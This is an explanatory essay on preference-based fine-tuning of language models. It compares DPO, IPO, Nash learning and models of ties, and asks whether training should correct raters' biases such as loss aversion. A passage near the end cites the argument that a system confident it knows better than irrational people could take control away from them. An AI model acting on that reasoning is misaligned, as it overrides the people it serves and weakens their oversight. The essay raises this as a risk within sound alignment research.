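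A policy with one adjustable number is an extreme case, and the general analysis covers only policies that stay close to the reference model. To test whether the problem matters in practice, Gopalan and colleagues built AuxDPO, a version of DPO that adds an adjustable term to the reward of each training response. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model scored 25.4%, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

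The improvement is large, but it doesn't prove that the limits of the policy were the main problem. The extra terms could also absorb errors in the labels, which would help even if the policy were perfectly flexible. Fitting an ordinary reward model to the same votes and testing it on prompts where the right order is known would better separate the two causes. If the reward model ranks the responses correctly and the DPO policy does not, the policy is the more likely cause. If both make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be the votes or the rater model.

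## Should a loss correct for raters' biases, and which methods can?

In the earlier example of the user whose program crashes, the developer might know that raters are loss-averse with a λ of 2.25. The rewards learned from their votes are 2 for a right diagnosis, 0 for the list of general checks, and −2.25 for a wrong diagnosis. The developer could divide the −2.25 by λ to recover the true value of −1, and train a policy that offers diagnoses. Alternatively, they could keep −2.25, because that is how bad a wrong diagnosis feels, and train a policy that offers the checks. Both policies use the same votes and the same accurate rater model, so the developer can't choose between them by collecting better data about raters.

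Most research on biased raters models a bias in order to correct for it and recover what the person values. KTO and Humanline instead optimise outputs for people's biased judgments. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes KTO as maximising the utility of outputs under prospect theory's value function, rather than the likelihood of people's preferences. Humanline also accounts for people's distorted sense of probability. KTO's default weights contain no loss aversion, so in practice it accommodates this bias very little. A developer who set the weights to match human loss aversion would be accommodating it deliberately.

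### Is loss aversion a mistake?

The best argument for correcting for loss aversion is that it depends on how the outcomes are worded. In the 1981 disease problem, describing identical outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved reversed the majority's choice, so at least one of the two majorities was responding to the wording.

A person can give losses extra weight and still be consistent, though. Someone who always values the three outcomes at 2, 0 and −2.25 obeys expected utility theory. Their choices become inconsistent only when the reference point changes with the description. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists loss aversion among people's systematic departures from optimal choice, but also argues that a rational agent need not follow expected utility theory. On this view, a departure from the theory does not by itself show that someone has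 made a mistake.

People may also overestimate how bad a loss will feel. In experiments published in 2006, Deborah Kermer and colleagues found that people who lost a gamble were less upset than they had predicted. A rater who imagines a wasted afternoon could make the same error.

The number of decisions matters too. If each diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right, a user who asks 100 such questions has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up worse off than with the general checks. Even a very loss-averse user would want the diagnoses if they judged the total. But a user with one question and a deadline that evening could reasonably prefer the checks.

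Other economists count the feeling of loss as part of a person's welfare. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, disappointment itself makes an outcome worse, so a policy that ignored it would give people outcomes they experience as worse. In AI training, however, raters don't experience the losses they judge. If raters are more or less loss-averse than users, matching the raters' bias doesn't serve the users.

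Behavioural welfare economics is the study of what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule in 2009. One option counts as better than another only if people never choose the other when both are available, in any setting the analyst considers relevant. If raters prefer the checks whether the question mentions time saved or time wasted, the checks count as better. If the wording reverses their choice, the rule does not rank the two options. The analyst may exclude settings in which people misunderstood the facts, but choosing which to exclude is partly a value judgement.

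Tan and colleagues would give more weight to choices that people make after longer thought. They link a person's preferences to how the person would act if "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". But reflection does not always lead people to the same answer. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of gambling questions on which many people's answers violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for one side.

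A reasonable policy is to correct the part of raters' loss aversion that disappears when they see the same outcomes in different words, and to keep the part that remains after they understand the consequences. This policy assumes that wording should not matter and that informed choices should count for more, and neither assumption comes from the raters' votes.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

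In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which includes all the person's biases and turns the reward into behaviour, but an observer sees only the behaviour.

Suppose a rater always picks the longer response. Several explanations fit:

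- The rater values length and chooses well.
- The rater values nothing and picks the longer response out of habit.
- The rater hates length and always picks the response they like least.

For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner (a rule that maps rewards to behaviour) that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. The observed behaviour therefore rules out no reward. More comparisons can't help, because all of these pairs of planner and reward predict every choice the rater will ever make.

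The same ambiguity exists in the Boltzmann formula. A 75% vote for A fits a rationality parameter b of 1 with A better by 1.10 just as well as it fits a b of −1 with A worse by 1.10. Developers avoid this problem by assuming that b is positive, which is sensible but not something they learned from the votes.

Scientists usually choose among theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Given any correct description of a person, a few more lines of code can turn it into one of these:

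- a reward of zero, with a planner that always produces the observed behaviour
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that maximises it
- the true reward with its sign reversed, and a planner that minimises instead of maximising

The descriptions with a reward of zero, or with a reward for whatever the person does, are about as simple as any that fit. The true description is probably more complex, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments that the true description is more complex, but they offer this as a conjecture. Whether or not it holds, the description with the reversed reward is about as complex as the true one, so we can't choose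 between those two by simplicity.

If we assume nothing about the planner, then for anything a system does, some reward that fits the rater's behaviour would make the system's loss at least half the worst possible loss. Real reward models are not necessarily that bad, because every real training loss contains assumptions about the planner. But the argument for the learned reward depends partly on those assumptions, so they need their own defence.

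### What can break the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which define what counts as roughly rational behaviour or as a plausible reward. People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. These assumptions are hard to write down, especially since they vary between cultures and even with the order of questions.

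Evidence about how a person decides can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker, but Bob is playing as if his is stronger. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that he will win. If we could read her decision procedure, we would see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. Reading it requires knowing what each step means, which is much harder for a brain than for a labelled program.

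Tan and colleagues suggest assuming resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. On this view, many biases are sensible shortcuts. The assumption makes it very implausible that a rater would deliberately pick the worst response, and Tan and colleagues say it "may avoid" the problem that simplicity leaves open. It also leads to testable predictions, such as fewer errors when raters have more time. It is less useful for loss aversion that persists after careful thought, because we can't tell from the assumption alone whether this aversion is a shortcut or a value.

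Correcting for raters' biases is risky because a system that is highly confident its judgment is better than an irrational person's has an incentive to overrule that person. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences "would take control away" from that person. Serving biases is risky too, since a manipulative advertisement also gives people what they will choose.

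### What each remedy changes

Developers can change the rater model, the data they collect, or the way raters answer.

| Remedy | Assumption it relaxes | Main cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity preference optimisation | Votes follow the logistic rule | Results depend on which responses raters compare | Any bias in the votes |
| Preference model with a Nash solution | Each response has its own score | Two responses per training step | Errors that most raters share |
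| Model of ties | Raters always prefer one response | An extra answer option and parameter | Differences that raters miss |
| Rater-specific parameters | Raters are equally careful | Rater identities and many labels per person | Biases common to all raters |
| Learned biases | The developer knows the bias in advance | An assumption about what counts as bias | Biases outside the assumed family |
| Repeated and reworded items | Each answer reports an existing preference | Extra labels | Stable biases and private readings of the question |
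| Response times | Only the choice is informative | Correcting for reading time | Fast, confident errors |
| Rankings of three or more | Pairs contain all the relevant information | More reading, and effects of the other options | Biases common to all raters |
| Training or instructing raters | Raters' habits are fixed | Time, fatigue and influence on judgement | Biases the training does not cover |

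### Identity preference optimisation

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from a general objective,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(p(y \succ y'))\big] - \beta \times \text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference}).$$

Here $y$ is a response from the policy, $y'$ is a response from a fixed comparison source, and $p(y \succ y')$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If Ψ turns a share into log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the objective has the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) leaves the share unchanged, so its objective is the policy's win rate minus the penalty.

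The loss for a rater who chose A over B is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the log-odds of A over B under the policy minus the same log-odds under the reference model. If a share $p$ of raters choose A, and these are the only two responses, the best $h$ is $(p - \tfrac12)/\beta$. The table shows how much training multiplies the odds of A when β is 0.1:

| Votes for A | DPO | IPO |
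|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 59,000 | 12 |
| 99% | about $10^{20}$ | 134 |
| 100% | no limit | 148 |

The same β need not mean the same strength in both methods, but no value of β limits how strongly DPO responds to a unanimous vote. This matters because most pairs have very few votes. If 80% of raters prefer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time, and DPO's best policy would then never produce B. Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF suffers less because reward models in practice underfit such votes, which keeps the reward gap finite. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise argues that IPO's bounded preference cannot overwhelm the KL penalty.

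IPO also handles random errors better than Bradley-Terry losses do. If 20% of labels flip at random, every margin $p - \tfrac12$ shrinks to 60% of its size, and a developer can undo that by lowering β to 60% of its value. The same flips shrink large Bradley-Terry gaps proportionally more than small ones, so no single change to β can undo them.

But IPO still reduces each response to its average win rate, so an easy win can count for too much. Among the tax solutions, A beats B and C with 60% of the vote each, and B beats C with 88%. If the comparison source produces all three equally often, and a comparison between identical responses counts as an even split, A's average win rate is 56.7% and B's is 59.3%. IPO therefore ranks B above A, as Bradley-Terry does, but by a smaller margin. With β = 0.1, IPO favours B by 1.3 to 1, compared with 3.4 to 1 for Bradley-Terry.

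On sparse data, IPO can even do worse than Bradley-Terry, because it adds vote margins (vote share minus 0.5) along a chain of comparisons, while Bradley-Terry adds log-odds. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and A beats C by 4 in reward, B beats D by 1.5 and D beats C by 1.5. Then A is better than B by 1. The margins are 0.48 for A over C and 0.32 for each of the other two pairs. IPO adds those two to get 0.64 for B over C, so it ranks B first even though the raters made no errors. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an exact formula for IPO's best policy, which depends on how the developer samples responses as well as on the raters' preferences and the reference model.

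The fixed target can also stop training too soon. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still favour the rejected response if the reference model favours it strongly enough. At β = 0.1, this happens when the reference model makes the rejected response more than 148 times as likely as the preferred one. If the reference model makes it 1,000 times as likely, a policy trained to zero loss would still make it about 7 times as likely.

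Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on simple problems with a handful of possible responses. The tests confirm that IPO avoids DPO's extreme policies but provide little evidence of how well it works with human raters.

### Preference models and Nash solutions

A preference model takes two responses together and predicts the share of raters who prefer one to the other. It doesn't need a score for either response, so it can represent cycles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most theoretical work instead uses rules like the logistic one, which can't represent cycles.

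When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) therefore looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the raters' preference.

Their example has three responses and three types of rater. Each type has a firm preference on one pair and is indifferent on the others, and together their preferences form a cycle. If the types are equally common, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. If one type is slightly rarer, the equilibrium shifts only slightly, but a Bradley-Terry reward model gives one response a slightly higher reward, and a policy that only maximises reward always gives that response.

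The KL penalty makes the contrast smaller in ordinary RLHF. If the rarer type makes up 30.3% of raters and the other two types 34.8% each, the best response's reward is only 0.03 higher than the middle one's. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three responses equally often, the RLHF policy picks them about 44%, 32% and 24% of the time. This split is less even than the equilibrium, but the policy is still far from always choosing one response.

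The Nash approach corrects the ranking of the tax solutions. A beats both others, so without a penalty the equilibrium is to give A every time. The result no longer depends on how often raters compare each pair, as long as the preference model predicts every pair accurately. But the equilibrium also follows the majority when the majority is wrong. If 55% of raters pick a padded answer over a better short one, the policy will always give the padded answer.

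The drawback is the extra computation during training. At each step, the policy generates a response, a second policy generates an opposing response, and the preference model compares the two. Munos and colleagues use a mixture of the current and initial policies as the opponent, which avoids storing old policies. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), an online version of IPO is equivalent to their algorithm.

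Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summaries with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge, so their results do not show whether human raters would notice a difference. There is little reason to expect a large one, because Bakshi and colleagues found that a model allowing cyclic preferences barely improved predictions of human votes in the Chatbot Arena data.

### Ties, careless raters and learned biases

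In 1970, the statistician R. R. Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties. The probability that a rater chooses $i$ over $j$ becomes

$$\frac{u_i}{u_i + u_j + \nu\sqrt{u_i u_j}},$$

where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the worths of the two responses and ν sets how common ties are. If A is worth three times as much as B and ν is 1, A gets 52% of the votes, B gets 17% and 30% are ties. A still wins 75% of the decisive votes, but the ties now supply separate evidence that the responses are close.

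Many developers drop ties or count each as half a vote for both responses. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, uses half votes in its loss. In the standard loss, two half-and-half labels have the same effect as one full vote for A and one for B, so the loss can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. A separate term for ties would distinguish them, but it would not expose the error in the loan function, because a rater who misses the error has good reason to press "no preference".

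Rater-specific parameters can account for differences in how carefully raters choose. If half the raters click at random and the rest follow the Bradley-Terry rule with a reward gap of 3, a single reward fitted to the pooled votes gives a gap of about 1. Fitting a separate b for each rater can show that half have a b near zero and recover the gap of 3 from the others. This requires a record of who made each choice and enough labeled pairs from each person. The model can also include a personal bias, such as a preference for longer responses.

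Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models can absorb many patterns of inconsistency, but argue that adding parameters does not settle how to handle them. A random answer to "Hello" contains no information about values, while an answer that changes with the question's wording may contain some if the wording is held fixed. A noise model could give both answers the same low weight, even though the first question should be dropped and the second rewritten.

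Biases that all raters share are harder to correct. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed learning people's biases together with their rewards, starting from the assumption that people are close to Boltzmann-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try. The method needs that assumption to rule out rewards that would make people wildly irrational. A strong bias could still end up in the learned reward, because the method prefers explanations in which people make only small mistakes.

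For text, developers usually name a suspected bias and give it a separate term. This worked well in the BA-DPO experiment with names, where the researchers knew the bias was a bias because they had added it. With real raters, a term for length would remove both a bias toward padding and a real wish for detail.

### Repeating and rewording the questions

Asking raters some questions twice is a cheaper way to learn what their answers mean. Ghafouri and colleagues match a check to each problem: repeating the same item in a later session to detect non-attitudes, rewording the same content to detect constructed preferences, and randomizing the order of options to detect habits such as picking the first one. In a small additional survey, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores when the wording of prompts changed minimally.

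The cost of repeating comparisons depends on what the developer wants to know. If a developer repeats 5% of 10,000 comparisons and raters make the same choice 68% of the time, the 500 repeats would measure that rate to within about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to judge the data set. But a rater who labelled 200 pairs would see only 10 repeats, leaving that rater's own rate uncertain by almost 30 points. A small set of repeats can therefore be enough to identify a bad question but not a careless rater. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open how much checking is worth paying for.

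Rewording is also the most direct test of framing effects such as loss aversion. Some raters could read that a program fixes nine bugs in ten, and others that it leaves one in ten. Any difference in their votes measures the effect of the wording. The test doesn't show which wording gives the right answer, and if raters prefer long answers under every wording, it would miss that preference.

Neither check can find raters who each read "helpful" consistently but differently from one another. To find them, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the question and testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

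### Response times and rankings

Response times give crude information about Alice's decision procedure. They take almost no effort to record, but no one has yet shown a result for long texts as strong as the one for tilted bars.

The interpretation of a slow answer also depends on the rater model. In the drift-diffusion model, a slow choice suggests that the options are close, so the reward gap should be small. Tan and colleagues would give a slow choice more weight because the person thought about it. Both readings can be true, since one concerns the size of the gap and the other its reliability. But a single response time isn't enough to tell whether a rater found the choice difficult or was being careful. And under the drift-diffusion model, a rater who instantly picks the longer response would appear to strongly prefer it.

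Rankings of three or more responses can distinguish groups of raters that separate pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose half the raters in one group rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in a second group all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, but B never comes first in the first group and comes first a third of the time in the second. Raheja and Pochhi describe a general result of this kind, that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses rather than separate comparisons.

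Reading more responses takes longer, and a decoy in the set may change how raters judge the others. The developer also has to fit each ranking as a whole, because splitting it into anonymous pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, discards the evidence about types of rater.

### Changing how raters answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get raters to answer as the model assumes, instead of fitting the model to the raters. Using the delivery-van game, they tested whether people would follow partial return (the rewards inside the clip), regret (how far the decisions fell short of the best ones) or change in expected return. Change in expected return counts both the rewards inside the clip and how promising the van's final position is. It differs from regret only when chance affects the outcome.

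Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of them and practised with feedback. A third set received no special training, but instead of the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", they were asked either which path had better immediate outcomes (for partial return) or which reflected better decision-making (for regret).

The researchers then checked whether the answers fitted the intended rule better than a control group's did, and whether a reward learned from the answers more often led to near-optimal driving.

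| Intervention | Intended rule | People (intervention, control) | Closer to the rule? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
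| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, game with luck | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, game with luck | Regret | 10, 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Showing people the numbers worked best, but it requires already knowing the reward that the method is supposed to learn. The result therefore shows that people can follow a rule, but not that a developer could use this method.

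Training people in partial return made their answers fit that rule much better, yet the learned reward led to near-optimal driving less often than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but in their summary of results they mark this case as going the wrong way. They attribute the failure to identification. Even perfect partial-return answers can leave the best policy undetermined, for instance because they can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. Eliminating misspecification therefore doesn't help if the rater model can't identify the reward.

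Training in regret failed differently. When people learned the rule in the van game and then judged a spaceship game, their answers moved no closer to regret. They reported more trouble concentrating than people trained in partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired them. The control group's answers were already close to regret without training, which also left less room for improvement.

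The learned reward still improved in that case, so something other than a closer fit to the rule must have caused the improvement. Chance is a plausible explanation, because each group had only ten people and the reward curves were judged by eye. This should also lower confidence in the other improvements from small groups.

In the game with luck, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to consider expected outcomes, but the answers moved significantly closer to regret instead. A developer who rewords a question therefore needs to measure the effect.

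These interventions help little when raters compare finished responses to a single prompt, because all three rules then give the same result. They could help more with long conversations and agents. They don't correct loss aversion, length bias or raters' failure to notice errors, because the training didn't cover them.

### Whose judgement is it after training?

Training raters to fit a model may replace their judgement with the designer's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how a person uses their underlying reward to answer, not the reward itself. For example, someone can say that a winning lottery ticket is better than a losing one, and also that buying the ticket was a bad decision. Asking for either judgement doesn't change what the person wants from money. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both, because together they reveal more than either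 alone.

The reply is convincing for the van game. Participants had learned that a sheep meant losing 50 points, and no wording of the question changed that. The experiments couldn't have detected a change in people's own values, because the researchers had supplied the values.

Raters of text bring their own values, and may form some of them while answering. An instruction to ignore length corrects raters who mistake padding for substance, but it also overrides the preferences of those who want the extra detail. Raters also respond to the purpose of the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes set aside their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

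The risk depends on what the raters' training covers. The designer can define the question by telling raters whether to judge a clip by its outcome or by the decisions in it. But if the designer tells them how much a wrong diagnosis should count against a right one, a reward model trained on their votes would return the designer's own value for λ.
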